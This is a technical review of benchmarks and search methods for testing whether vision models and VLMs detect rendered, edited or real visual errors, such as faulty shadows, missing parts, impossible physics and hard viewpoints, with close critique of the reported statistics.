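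How far to trust a flag also depends on how common faulty images are. Suppose the trained LLaVA checks 10,000 images, of which 100 are faulty. It flags nearly all of the 100, but it also flags 14.2% of the 9,900 sound ones, or about 1,400 images, so only about one flagged image in fifteen is faulty.

### The same errors, made another way

The models also had to name the violation, choosing among the ten or "clean". Esfahani and colleagues score this with macro-F1. For each label, precision is the share of the model's uses of the label that were right, and recall is the share of the images with that label that the model found. F1 combines them:

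**F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)**

Macro-F1 is the average F1 over all eleven labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. Always giving the same label scores 1.5%.

The other two test sets change something that training held constant. The appearance shift uses new shapes, materials and lighting. The intervention shift keeps the familiar look but makes each violation by a method not used in training. For instance, if the training images had wrong shadows made by changing the lighting, the test images have copied shadows. The researchers matched the size and strength of the visible change between the methods, so that the new errors would not simply be fainter. The table shows results for the trained LLaVA, the only model with published results on the shifted sets. Box overlap is the area shared by the model's box and the correct one, divided by the total area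 they cover.

| Test images | Sound or faulty (macro-F1) | Which violation (macro-F1) | Box overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| New scenes, familiar look and methods | 94.8% | 64.0% | 60.5% |
| New look | 86.7% | 52.4% | 50.6% |
| New ways of making the errors | 77.9% | 40.8% | 41.7% |
| People, on scenes of the first kind | 96.0% | 82.0% | 74.0% |

The drop from 64.0% to 40.8% is far larger than the margin of error, which is at most 2.6 points. If a model had learned where a shadow belongs, the method the program used to misplace it should make little difference. The drop is therefore good evidence that LLaVA had partly learned to recognize the traces left by a particular method.

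The model still reported a fault in most of the faulty images, but it often named the wrong one. If it still accepted 86% of the sound images, a score of 77.9% means that it missed about 47 of the 500 faulty ones, compared with 2 in the standard set.

The labels account for some of the low scores. Wrong shadow direction is very close to disagreeing shading, and floating object is very close to impossible occlusion. A model that detected every error but always used one label for both members of each pair would score only 75.8%. In an earlier trial, LLaVA never correctly identified disagreeing shading or impossible occlusion. Esfahani and colleagues say that it called the impossible occlusions "floating object", but this can't be right, because the F1 of 0.997 they report for "floating object" is too high for 150 wrong uses of that label. In the same trial, the missing contact shadow, which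 is the violation with the halo, scored 0.990, which could come from good perception of contact or from the halo.

The 40.8% result leaves other questions open. The human raters saw 220 images, all from the standard set. If people also find the new errors harder to name, part of the model's 23-point loss comes from the images. LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023, and its image processing was frozen, so training could change how it described an image but not what it extracted from one. Stronger models might lose less, or they might learn the program's traces faster. A useful next test would give both versions of each error to a current VLM that has not been trained on them. That model could not have learned the program's traces, so any difference between the versions would have to come from how visible the errors are.

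### Wrong assemblies

An assembly can be wrong even when every part is sound and firmly attached. Two older studies from Eindhoven used synthetic training images to catch such mistakes on a real object. In *IndustReal*, Schoonbeek, Houben and colleagues (2023) used a headset camera to film 27 people building and modifying a 3D-printed toy car. They gave each participant some instructions with errors, and participants also made mistakes of their own. The recordings contain 38 wrongly completed steps, including a missing washer and a nut used in place of a screw.

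Because the car's 3D models are public, the team could render 100,000 training images of it in the Unity game engine. They trained an object detector in four ways and tested it on the real footage, in frames where the annotators had marked the state of the car. The score is average precision, averaged over the states:

| Training images | Score |
|---|---|
| Renders only | 0.573 |
| Real footage only | 0.753 |
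| Renders first, then real footage | 0.779 |
| Both together | 0.838 |

Renders were useful when added to real footage but were a poor substitute for it. Even the best detector still did poorly on wrongly assembled cars, with an average precision of 0.23 and a false-positive rate of 65%. When someone had used a nut instead of a screw, it classified the car as complete and correct. The detector assigns each frame to one of a list of known states, so it tends to label a faulty car as the correct state it most resembles. Adding every possible mistake to the list is infeasible for an object with 36 parts.

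*Find the Assembly Mistakes* (Lehman, Schoonbeek and colleagues, 2024) does not use the list. Its network, StateDiffNet, compares a picture of the intended state with a picture of the actual one and marks the parts that differ. The training set consists entirely of renders, a million images showing 5,000 states of the toy car from 200 camera positions each. The states were made by removing parts at random. To get the correct mask for a training pair, the program renders the actual state again from the camera position used for the picture of the intended state, then compares the part masks.

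The network found missing parts in real photographs when each was paired with a render of the intended state. It also found parts facing the wrong way, although its training pairs differed only in which parts were present. It failed on undamaged parts attached in the wrong place. The team judged these results by eye from examples, so there is no error rate for real images.

In a further experiment on renders, Lehman and colleagues found that the task is much easier when the cameras match. One version of their model, trained on perfectly aligned images, compared them point by point. It did very well, even on parts that had never changed during training, because it only had to detect differing pixels, but it failed when the object was turned even slightly. Another version could cope with a turned object but could not handle unfamiliar parts, and the team suspects that it had memorised where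 each part belongs from each angle. A matched pair shown side by side therefore mostly tests whether a model can spot differences between images. Showing one image at a time or moving the camera is a better test of whether it understands the object.

### Contradictions between views

In *Multimodal Language Models Cannot Spot Spatial Inconsistencies*, Khangaonkar, Rad and Pirsiavash (2026) start with three rendered views of the same room, taken from different camera positions in Hypersim, a collection of realistic indoor scenes. They erase an object, such as a chair, from the second view, use a program to fill the hole, and paste in the same object as it appears in the third view. The object now stands at an angle that doesn't fit the room. The model sees the first view, with letters on its objects, and the altered second view, and has to name the object that doesn't fit.

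On 615 such pairs, people chose correctly 84.8% of the time, and GPT-5, the best model tested, did so 34.2% of the time. Since pasting can leave traces, the researchers ran two controls. In one, they pasted the chair back into its own picture unchanged, which leaves the traces without the contradiction. In the other, they left the picture unaltered. For the controls, "correct" means naming the object that the builder would have altered.

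| Second view | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-VL 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object pasted from another angle | 34.2% | 29.4% | 27.6% |
| Same object pasted back | 15.1% | 13.8% | 21.3% |
| Nothing altered | 13.7% | 15.3% | 22.0% |

The traces alone didn't help the models. But the last row is well above 7.9%, the score for guessing, when it should be close to it. The builder picked objects that filled 5 to 10% of the picture, and the models probably tend to name objects of that sort. Only about 6 of Qwen's 27.6 points come from anything visible in the altered picture, compared with about 20 points for GPT-5.

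The control pastes an object back into its own picture, so it doesn't test the effect of resizing. An object from another view has to be resized to fit, which may make it slightly blurrier or sharper than its surroundings. Larger traces do help, since GPT-5's score rose to 48.0% when Khangaonkar and colleagues made the program fill a much bigger area around the object.

In *Same Space or Not*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) edit the 3D scene and render it again with Blender or in a Unity-based simulator, rather than pasting changes into an image. Each of their 1,000 questions has four pictures of a room from different positions. Three show the original scene and one shows the edited scene, and the model has to find the odd one out and explain why. The extra views are needed because a model with only two could notice a contradiction but not tell which view was wrong.

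Many questions include a distractor, an unaltered view that looks altered. In one example, two pictures lack a basketball. The first shows an empty spot where the ball should be, which contradicts the other pictures. In the second, that spot is outside the frame, so there is no contradiction.

| Edit | Questions | People | GPT-6 Astra Pro | GPT-6 Astra Pro, with a valid reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
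| Two objects swapped | 101 | 97.0% | 92.1% | 85.2% |
| Detail changed, e.g. colour | 101 | 97.0% | 83.2% | 78.2% |
| Room mirrored | 101 | 95.1% | 64.4% | 56.4% |
| Object deleted | 101 | 98.0% | 61.4% | 57.4% |
| Object moved | 250 | 71.6% | 27.2% | 20.4% |
| Object rotated | 346 | 76.0% | 7.2% | 5.2% |
| All | 1,000 | 83.3% | 39.7% | 34.9% |

The other five models scored below 25%. The overall scores depend on the mix of edits, since moved and rotated objects make up 60% of the questions. If every kind of edit counted equally, GPT-6 Astra Pro would score 56% and people 89%.

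On rotated objects, the model scored well below the 25% expected from guessing, probably because the distractors drew it to wrong answers. In a 100-question trial, Cao and colleagues replaced the distractor with a clear frontal view of the original scene. GPT-6 Astra Pro then answered every question about deleted and swapped objects correctly, and its score on moved objects rose from below 30% to above 60%. Much like StateDiffNet, it can detect changes when the views line up but loses track of the room's layout when they don't.

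Providing the camera positions also helps. On another set of 100 questions, GPT-6 Astra Pro scored 40% with instructions on how to compare the views, and 61% when it also received the camera positions from the scene file. For moved objects, the score rose from 20% to 70%. This suggests that the model struggles to work out how much of a change in the picture comes from the camera's movement.

The researchers ran 17 programs that pick the picture least similar to the other three. These scored between 16.9% and 21.7%, so the answer can't be found from overall appearance alone. The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 700 of the questions and tested it on 201 from other rooms. Training on answers alone raised its score from 21.9% to 33.3%, and adding explanations raised it to 41.8%. But the training and test questions come from the same seven sources and the same editing programs. The gain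 was not tested under an equivalent of the intervention shift, and it should be, given the fall in LLaVA's score in the Mitsuba benchmark. The trained model was also inconsistent, answering only 11.9% of the questions correctly in all four orders of the pictures.

### Impossible events in video

Some errors show only over time. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,416 short videos, rendered in Unreal Engine, in which objects may break four basic rules: objects keep existing when out of sight, keep their shape, move without jumps, and don't pass through one another.

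The videos come in sets of four, which controls for more than a pair does. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path that may or may not have a brick obstacle on it:

| | Ball rolls straight on | Ball changes course |
|---|---|---|
| No obstacle | possible | impossible |
| Obstacle | impossible | possible |

A model has to consider the obstacle and the ball's path together to tell whether a video is possible, because each occurs once in a possible video and once in an impossible one. In a single pair, the two videos might differ only in the ball's path, and a model could learn to label any video where the ball rolls straight on as impossible.

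People judged 96.4% of the videos correctly, by majority vote among three viewers. The best VLM, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 55.6%, where guessing gives 50%. That score overstates its usual performance, because the table reports each model's best result over many runs. VLMs have improved a great deal since then, so these scores are out of date. The videos can also test models that predict what comes next. V-JEPA 2, which Meta trained to predict the missing parts of a video in a compressed form, scored 57.5%. Bordes and colleagues used its prediction error as a measure of surprise and assumed that the error would be larger for an impossible video.

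Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, tested that assumption with a set of four clips of a simpler scene. A ball falls towards either a solid platform or an opening, and then either stops at that height or keeps falling. The ball should stop on the platform and fall through the opening, and the other two outcomes are physically impossible. They rendered 256 versions of the scene. V-JEPA 2's average error was higher for the stopping ball in both settings, so the error depended on how the ball moved rather than on whether the motion was physically possible.

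Next they chose one error threshold and counted any video above it as impossible. This rule had a balanced accuracy of 80.7% over the opening and 27.1% over the platform, an average of 53.9%. A test that used only the opening would have made the model look competent, and the average alone would have hidden the difference between the two.

V-JEPA 2's internal features hold some information about physics. When Hristov and colleagues trained a simple classifier on these features for IntPhys 2, it correctly judged 57.9% of the videos from unseen scenes. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026), the same kind of classifier scored between about 55% and 68% on features from several video models. These scores are above chance but far below people's.

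### Defects that nobody introduced

A builder who introduces an error knows exactly what it is and where. Accidental defects come in mixtures, some are barely visible, and people have to decide which ones are there. For *3D-DefectBench*, Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2026) collected 1,006 textured 3D objects that two versions of Roblox's text-to-3D generator had made from short prompts. Five trained annotators rotated and zoomed each object and marked which of nine possible defects it had. VLMs then judged the objects from six rendered views and the prompt.

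The table shows some of the results, averaged over 12 judges and measured against the majority vote on about half of the objects. The first column covers all 1,006 objects and shows how many had the defect according to the annotators.

| Defect | Objects with it | Judges' precision | Judges' recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing parts | 6% | 14% | 35% |
| Poor shape or surface | 24% | 31% | 50% |
| Misplaced or overlapping texture | 55% | 56% | 19% |
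| Shadows painted into the texture | 73% | 69% | 60% |
| Noise, blur or grain | 82% | 89% | 31% |

If recall is higher than precision, the judges report a defect more often than people do. Based on these averages, the judges reported missing parts on roughly 15% of objects, more than twice as often as people. They reported noise on about 29%, compared with 82% for people. They generally reported rare defects too often and common ones too rarely.

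Precision is also hard to interpret without the first column. When the judges reported misplaced texture, they were right 56% of the time, but 55% of objects picked at random would have had the defect. For missing parts, precision was only 14%, but that is more than twice the rate from picking at random.

Some of the disagreement comes from the human labels. Two 3D artists who had written the marking rules labelled 129 objects that the annotators also labelled. The two groups agreed on 79% of the shape labels and 58% of the texture labels. Zhao and colleagues repeated the comparison using only labels on which both artists agreed. The judges again reported missing parts too often and misplaced texture too rarely, but they now reported painted-in shadows too often instead of too rarely. Only errors that go in the same direction under both sets of labels can safely be attributed to the judges.

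To see how much the pictures matter, the researchers tried 84 combinations of camera views, image types and prompts with eight judges. They measured agreement with people by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing or for always giving the same answer, and 1 for perfect agreement. For defects of shape, the best and worst levels of each choice differed by this much:

| Choice | Difference in agreement |
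|---|---|
| Which VLM judges | 0.17 |
| Image type (colour, depth, surface direction) | 0.02 |
| Camera views (six or fourteen) | 0.02 |
| Prompt | 0.01 |

Six views did as well as fourteen, and adding depth images to the colour ones didn't help. Removing colour made results worse, perhaps partly because the annotators had looked at coloured objects. The same change often helped one judge and hurt another, and these effects largely cancel in the average, so the views can change verdicts even when the average difference is small. All the views were arranged in a grid in a single picture, so the test didn't measure whether a judge would gain from receiving fourteen separate pictures.

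Every view had the same uniform light from all sides and a black background. This lighting removes most of the shading that reveals dents and lumps on a matt surface, so the judges had to find poor surfaces mainly from outlines and texture. Rendering the same objects again with a lamp to one side would show whether the uniform light made poor surfaces harder to find.

GPT-6 Astra, which Zhao and colleagues added after the main study, reached 0.30 for shape, while the next-best judge reached 0.22. A single trained annotator, compared with the majority of the other four on about half of the objects, reached 0.32. For texture, GPT-6 Astra reached 0.17 and the annotator reached 0.29.

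These differences matter when a developer uses a judge to choose between two generators. Zhao and colleagues compared two versions of the Roblox generator on the same 462 prompts. The human labels showed a significant difference between the versions on six of the nine defects. GPT-5.4 picked the same version as worse for five of the six, Claude Sonnet 4.6 for one and Mistral Small for none.

A developer can test a judge before relying on it by introducing known defects into some of the generated objects, for example by deleting a wheel that people have confirmed is there. The share of deleted wheels that the judge reports is its recall, with no dispute over labels. People still need to check its false alarms, because the objects may also have defects that the developer didn't introduce.

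## Searching for the variants on which a model fails

In the tests described so far, the builder chose the variants before running any model. In a search, an algorithm proposes settings for the scene, the renderer turns them into an image, and the model answers. The algorithm then uses the score for that answer to choose the next settings, so most of the later images show the conditions the model handles worst.

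Shu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying Model Weakness with Adversarial Examiner*, distinguish the two quantities that a test can estimate. Applied to a set of objects and a range of scene settings, they are:

**average case = average over objects of the average error over all settings**

**worst case = average over objects of the largest error at any setting**

The search must cover only settings at which a person could still name the object. Otherwise the worst case it finds will be an image in which nobody could see the object.

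### Grid search and random search

A grid search renders a full factorial design, which soon becomes impractical. Shu and colleagues searched over nine settings, including the strength and position of a lamp and the position of the camera. With five values per setting, a grid would need 5⁹, or nearly two million, images per object.

Random search draws each setting at random and ignores earlier results. Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) used it in *Strike (with) a Pose* on 30 objects from road traffic, such as a school bus and a traffic light. They rotated and moved each object at random and showed the renders to Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier from 2015. For the median object, the classifier got 3.09% of the poses right.

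Inception-v3 recognised 83% of the 3D models in ordinary views, compared with 77% of ImageNet photographs, so the 3D models weren't the main problem. But the random poses included objects so far from the camera that they looked tiny, and most of the correct answers were for nearby objects. A narrower range of distances would have reduced the share of errors.

Alcorn and colleagues then tested other networks on poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified with high confidence. AlexNet got 99.9% of them wrong, ResNet-50 99.4%, and the object detector YOLOv3 75.5%. AlexNet's result is almost no evidence that the failures carry over, because it also got 99.7% of random poses wrong. Better evidence is that 27.7% of ResNet-50's wrong answers were the same wrong label that Inception-v3 had given, out of 1,000 possible labels.

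Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to newer models in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*. The models had to choose between two names for each rotated object, so guessing would give 50%. People with unlimited time got 98.9% right, Gemini 1.5 Flash got 97.7%, and the best of five image classifiers got 70.1%. GPT-4 and Claude models of the time also did much worse on rotated objects than on upright ones. Nearly half the rotated images were ones that another classifier, EfficientNet, had got wrong. Choosing images this way can put similar networks at a disadvantage, so the paper also reports results on the rest, where people were still nearly perfect and the best classifier reached 82%.

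### Following a gradient

Random search wastes the information in each result. Suppose a classifier's confidence that it sees a mug is 0.80 with the camera at an elevation of 29 degrees and 0.74 at 31 degrees. The slope is

**(0.74 − 0.80) / (31 − 29) = −0.03 per degree**

so the search should raise the camera further. The list of such slopes, one for each setting, is the gradient. This method, called finite differences, works with any renderer but needs two renders per setting at every step.

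A differentiable renderer gets all the slopes in one calculation. Along with the image, it computes how much each pixel would change if a setting changed slightly. The classifier can already supply the slope of its score with respect to each pixel, so the program multiplies the two and adds up the results over all the pixels:

**slope for a setting = sum over pixels of (score change per pixel change) × (pixel change per setting change)**

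Alcorn and colleagues compared the methods on the harder task of finding a pose that makes the classifier give one particular wrong label. Random search succeeded in 78% of trials, finite differences in 92%, and an early differentiable renderer in only 32%. They found that the renderer's gradients were very noisy and caution that its result isn't directly comparable with the other two.

*Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2018) presents a differentiable renderer that calculates derivatives with exact formulas. The formulas apply to matt surfaces lit by distant lights, with no light bouncing between objects. The renderer describes the lighting with 147 numbers, 49 for each of red, green and blue, so brightness can change only gradually with direction. The search changed these numbers, or moved the vertices of the object's mesh, until a ResNet classifier gave the wrong answer.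 This usually took fewer than ten steps and a few seconds.

| Found against ResNet | AlexNet also wrong | DenseNet also wrong | ResNet wrong from new views, after a search on five views |
|---|---|---|---|
| New lighting | 81.2% | 43.5% | 64.2% |
| New shape | 70.3% | 40.1% | 3.6% |

A harmful light thus causes errors from many views, while a harmful change of shape mostly does so only from the views used in the search. Liu and colleagues also added 100 rendered images to a classifier's training data and tested the classifier on 500 photographs of oranges under projected light. Accuracy was 4.6% without the renders, 40.4% when they were lit randomly and 65.8% when they used lighting found by the search. Every photograph showed an orange, so a classifier that had only become more likely to answer "orange" would also have improved.

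Differentiable renderers such as Mitsuba 3 have become much more capable since then. But *UNDREAM* (2025), which tries to connect them to Unreal Engine, reports that they still lack features such as complex weather and take expertise to set up, while Unreal Engine offers realistic simulation without gradients. Computing gradients also requires access to the internals of the model being tested, which the companies behind most leading VLMs don't provide.

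### A learned policy: the adversarial examiner in LychSim

A policy needs no gradients from either the renderer or the model. It is a probability distribution over scene settings, and the search gradually shifts it towards settings that gave bad results. Ma and colleagues built such a search, called an adversarial examiner, into LychSim. It tests Segment Anything (SAM), a model from Meta that outlines objects in images, and changes only the camera position. Each round goes as follows:

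1. The policy draws a camera position from a sphere around the target object.
2. LychSim moves the camera there and renders the image, along with the object's exact mask.
3. SAM outlines the object in the image.
4. The program computes the overlap between SAM's outline and the exact mask.
5. The program turns this into a reward that is higher when the overlap is lower, and updates the policy.

The policy is Gaussian, meaning that it draws positions from a bell curve around a centre. Ruiz, Kortylewski and colleagues (2021), in *Simulated Adversarial Testing of Face Recognition Models*, one of the studies that Ma and colleagues follow, keep the width of the curve fixed and learn only its centre. With the constant width absorbed into the step size, the update rule is

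**new centre = old centre + step size × average of [(position − old centre) × (reward − average reward)]**

In an example update for the mug with made-up numbers, the centre is at azimuth 30°, the reward is 1 minus the overlap, and the average reward is 0.13.

| Azimuth | Overlap | Reward | Reward − average | Position − centre | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20° | 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.08 | −10 | 0.80 |
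| 28° | 0.92 | 0.08 | −0.05 | −2 | 0.10 |
| 34° | 0.88 | 0.12 | −0.01 | +4 | −0.04 |
| 42° | 0.73 | 0.27 | +0.14 | +12 | 1.68 |

The products average 0.635, so with a step size of 10 the centre moves by about 6 degrees to 36°, towards the view that SAM handled worst. The next positions are drawn from around 36°, and the process repeats.

Ma and colleagues show failures on common objects in simple surroundings, but they give no failure rate and no comparison with random camera positions. A low overlap also doesn't always mean that SAM failed. If only a sliver of the object is visible, an error of a few pixels can sharply lower the score. SAM may also have outlined the mug's handle perfectly when the program was scoring it against the whole mug. Requiring a minimum number of visible pixels would exclude the slivers.

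A search for failures gets many attempts, so it should have to beat random sampling over the same range with the same number of renders. Ruiz and colleagues searched for rendered faces that a recognition network fails to match with another view of the same person. The network got 99.9% of 1,000 uniformly random cases right, but 51 of 100 searches found a failure. Those searches took 12,587 steps in total, or 247 steps per failure. Ruiz and colleagues call this about four times as efficient as uniform sampling, but the ratio is very uncertain because the uniform sample contained only one failure. When they drew faces from a wide bell curve instead, without any learning, 0.7% failed, or about one in 143. This is a higher rate than the searches achieved, though those draws may have included more extreme faces.

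Shu and colleagues tested their search on a classifier with a known weakness. They trained the classifier only on views between 30 degrees below and 30 degrees above the horizontal, then searched all elevations for failures. As expected, the classifier's failures on a can formed two large groups, views from above and views from below.

### 99% on average and 0% at worst

Suppose a model has to recognise 100 mugs from any azimuth. It fails on each mug within a single range 3.6 degrees wide, and the range is different for every mug. Since 3.6 degrees is 1% of the circle, the model's average accuracy is 99%. Its worst-case accuracy is 0%, because every mug has an angle at which the model fails.

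A second model never recognises five of the mugs and always recognises the other 95:

| | Average accuracy | Mugs recognised at every angle |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 99% | 0% |
| Model B | 95% | 95% |

Which model is better depends on the task, so neither column is enough to choose between them. A is better for sorting photographs because it makes a fifth as many mistakes as B. B is better for a robot that must keep a mug in sight while moving around it, as long as none of the five difficult mugs is in the kitchen.

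Ordinary testing would mostly miss A's weakness. A grid with a view every 30 degrees hits the 3.6-degree bad range for only 12% of the mugs (3.6 / 30). With n random views, the chance of hitting it is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 10% for 10 views, 63% for 100 and 95% for 300. A search guided by the model's confidence finds the bad range sooner only if confidence declines gradually towards it. If confidence drops suddenly, the search does no better than random sampling.

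A failure found this way proves that the model can fail, but it doesn't tell the builder how often the model will fail in use, because the search was looking for failures. If people put mugs down at random angles, model A fails 1% of the time. If a dishwasher rack holds every mug at exactly the angle that model A gets wrong, the model fails every time. The share of failures among the variants the search proposed doesn't estimate either rate, so the builder still needs a random sample from the conditions of use.

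The worst case a search finds also depends on how long it runs. Shu and colleagues tested a ResNet-34 on one 3D model from each of 55 classes and reported its average confidence in the correct class. They searched with a learned policy and with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a smooth surface to all the results so far and next tests a point where the surface predicts a bad result or is still uncertain.

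| Steps per object | 0 | 100 | 300 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 69.0% | 68.6% | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| Bayesian optimisation | 64.2% | 54.9% | 48.1% | 45.6% |

If the learned policy had stopped after 100 steps, the classifier would have looked robust. A search that finds no failures is therefore weak evidence that none exist, and a published worst-case score should be reported with the number of search steps.

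Knowing how far a failure extends to nearby variants is more informative than knowing about a single failure. *PoseExaminer* (Liu, Kortylewski and Yuille, 2023) tested programs that estimate a person's posture from an image. It ran several searches at once and rewarded them for staying apart, so that they would find different failures. Starting from each failure, it then widened the range of joint angles for as long as the program kept failing. A failure that covers a wide range is harder to dismiss as a fluke, although the range may still include postures that people hardly ever adopt.

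### Does the search find faults in the renderer?

An algorithm that searches for bad scores will favor any setting that produces them, including settings where the rendering is faulty. If light leaks through a wall at one camera position, or the camera slips inside the mug and shows the back of its surface, the search will tend to go there. The model's wrong answer then reflects a fault in the picture. This objection is serious, and it gets stronger the longer the search runs, because a long search tries more strange settings.

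The search that Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe in *AdvDreamer Unveils* starts from a single photograph. It cuts out the main object, uses a program to estimate its 3D shape, turns and moves it, and uses an image generator to put it back. At first the search drifted towards distorted objects, so they added a network that rewards natural-looking images. GPT-4o's average rating for realism rose from 1.60 to 2.52 on what appears to be a five-point scale, so many of the images were still far from convincing.

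Ruan and colleagues then posed 12 real objects in the ways the search had found and filmed them, which gave 3,807 frames. OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, recognised all the objects in their natural poses and none in the generated failures. It got 51.3% right on the film. The poses were therefore difficult for real objects too, but roughly half of the apparent failure disappeared. They attribute this gap to differences in the data and the camera, but faults in the generated images would explain it equally well.

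The sensible reply to the objection is to treat every found failure as a candidate until it has passed some checks:

- Ask the model again. If a VLM answers wrongly at random 1% of the time, a search with 1,000 renders will collect about ten failures that mean nothing.
- Render the scene again with a new random seed, more light samples and, if possible, another renderer.
- Render nearby settings. A failure that vanishes when the camera moves by a tenth of a degree may come from a single bad pixel pattern. *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, a 2023 paper, searches for whole distributions of bad viewpoints partly for this reason, to reduce the effect of differences between real objects and their computer models.
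- Show the image to people who haven't seen the object before, and drop it if they can't answer.
- Rebuild a sample of the remaining failures with real objects and a camera.

The builder should publish how many candidates passed each check. The same checks should be applied to a random sample of renders that the model got right. Otherwise the builder removes faulty images only from the model's failures, which inflates its score.

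## Photographs taken or edited under control

Ruan and colleagues posed and filmed 12 real objects to check failures they had found with an image generator. Such pictures are realistic, but posing objects by hand is slow. A benchmark builder can also edit an existing photograph or generate a picture with a model. All three methods are alternatives to rendering, but they offer less control than a scene file.

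### ObjectNet: photographs taken to order

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to photograph objects in their own homes. For each photograph, an app specified an object, one of four rooms, one of three viewpoints (from above, from the side or at 45 degrees) and one of 50 rotations. It then drew a box with labelled faces over the phone's camera image, and the worker lined the object up with the box to within about 20 degrees. Workers almost never saw an example of the object, because seeing a particular mug, for instance, could have steered them towards that kind of mug.

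Barbu and colleagues collected 95,824 photographs from 5,982 workers and kept 50,000, covering 313 kinds of object. Nearly a quarter of the photographs showed a picture on a screen, apparently because the worker didn't own the object. Each photograph took about a minute and a half, and workers earned an average of $10 an hour. If rejected photographs were also paid for, each one kept cost about 50 cents.

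The method can't produce matched pairs, since each photograph may show a different mug in a different kitchen. It also rules out most deliberate errors, because the researchers couldn't ask workers to damage their belongings, for example by snapping the handle off a mug.

Barbu and colleagues tested six ImageNet-trained classifiers, dating from 2012 to 2018, on the 113 ObjectNet classes that are also in ImageNet. Accuracy was 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet's photographs of those classes. Seven people named the objects in the pictures correctly about 95% of the time. Retraining the last layer of ResNet-152 on eight ObjectNet photographs per class raised its accuracy from 29% to 39%, and 64 per class raised it only to 50%.

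They blame the drop on the unusual rooms, rotations and viewpoints. As evidence, they report that accuracy differed by about 15 points between the best and worst room, 20 between rotations and 15 between viewpoints. But they ranked the rooms from best to worst separately for each class before averaging over the classes, which produces a gap even if the room has no effect. With about 40 photographs per class in each room and an accuracy of 29%, chance alone would separate the best room from the worst by about 15 points, or a little less because some classes are much easier than others. The figure for rooms is therefore almost worthless as evidence. The rendered sweeps, in which the same object appears at every level, are much better evidence that viewpoint matters.

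### How much of the drop was clutter

Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, suspected that the photographs contained too many objects. ImageNet photographs often show one object close up, while a mug in someone's kitchen has other objects around it, and a classifier that must give one label may name one of those. Borji drew a box around the target in all 18,574 photographs of the 113 classes shared with ImageNet and ran six classifiers on the cropped photographs. Accuracy was 20 to 30 percentage points higher than on the whole photographs. For bananas, it rose from 27% to 70%.

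Borji's scores on whole pictures were lower than those of Barbu and colleagues, who had not yet released their code. Compared with their published scores, cropping recovered only about 10 to 15 points of the loss. Borji estimates that a gap of at least 15 points would remain even if cropping added 30 points to their best result. Borji also found some wrong labels and some photographs that people can hardly identify.

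Cropping removes a flaw in the test, but it also enlarges the object and cuts away most of the room, which Barbu and colleagues had varied on purpose. Cropping the picture requires knowing where the object is. Borji's result therefore shows that finding the object among others was a large part of the difficulty, and a robot in a kitchen has that difficulty too.

These results are now out of date. *DINOv3* (2025), which introduced one of the encoders that Leinberger tested, reports 78.6% on ObjectNet for a large version of that encoder. SigLIP 2, which like CLIP learned from captioned images, reached 84.4% on ObjectNet and 83.1% on ImageNet by choosing the best-fitting class name. The two test sets contain different classes, so these scores don't prove that the gap has closed, but it is now far smaller than 40 points.

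Training data seems to explain much of the improvement. A large ConvNeXt trained on labelled ImageNet photographs scored 89.6% on ImageNet with corrected labels and 55.0% on ObjectNet, while a large SigLIP 2 scored 90.1% and 75.0%. Two models that score about the same on ordinary photographs can be 20 points apart on staged ones, much as Bordes and colleagues found with renders.

### Photographs with one part removed

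Image editing can remove parts from objects, which Barbu and colleagues couldn't ask their workers to do. *MissingBench-Verified* consists of 452 pairs made from 175 photographs on Wikimedia Commons, a public archive. Each pair contains an untouched photograph and a copy without a part that the object needs to work, such as the handlebar of a bicycle or the spout of a kettle. The researchers removed 64% of the parts with Nano Banana 2, a generative image editor, and the rest with a manual eraser.

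Three annotators looked at all 904 pictures in random order, without knowing which ones were edited. They answered the same question as the models, which was whether the part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible. They also rated signs of editing from 1 to 5. The researchers edited a picture again if two annotators still saw the part in the edited version, missed it in the original, or rated the editing 4 or higher, which happened for 21 items.

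The researchers asked nine VLMs the question in October 2026, one picture at a time. The table shows six of them. For the last column, the researchers gave each model its first answer and a made-up detector report saying that the part was "not detected", then asked it to reconsider.

| Viewer | Originals right | Edited pictures right | Edited pictures right after the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.1% | 70.1% | 76.3% |
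| Qwen3.8 Omni Flash | 96.5% | 60.4% | 76.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98.5% | 54.2% | 61.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.8% | 46.9% | 62.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 96.5% | 45.1% | 75.0% |
| MiMo v2.6 Pro | 96.2% | 39.6% | 57.7% |
| Annotators | 100.0% | 97.6% | not tested |

The models averaged 50.6% on the edited pictures. When they were wrong, they usually answered that the missing part was clearly visible rather than hard to see. The annotators' 97.6% is an upper limit, since their own answers decided which pictures the researchers redid. They also saw both versions of every object, so they may have remembered a part from the original. These effects are still far too small to explain the gap between the annotators and the models.

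The models tend to fail on the same pictures. If their errors were independent, all nine models would fail on fewer than one of the 452 items, and all nine would succeed on fewer than one. In fact, all nine failed on 73 items and all nine succeeded on 72. Some missing parts are therefore hard for VLMs in general, and a builder could learn a lot by sorting the 73 items by the type of part and its size in the picture.

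Individual answers are much less stable than overall scores. When the researchers repeated the question, no model's score moved by more than 4 points, but GLM 5.3 FlashX switched between "not visible" and another answer on 101 of the 452 items.

The detector report helped every model, but between 44% and 85% of the wrong first answers stayed wrong. The researchers conclude that a VLM shouldn't be the only check on a safety-critical part, which seems right. The test doesn't show that the models used the report sensibly, because they received it only for edited pictures, where it was true. A model that always followed the report would have scored 100%. Giving the same report with the originals would show how many correct answers a false report would change.

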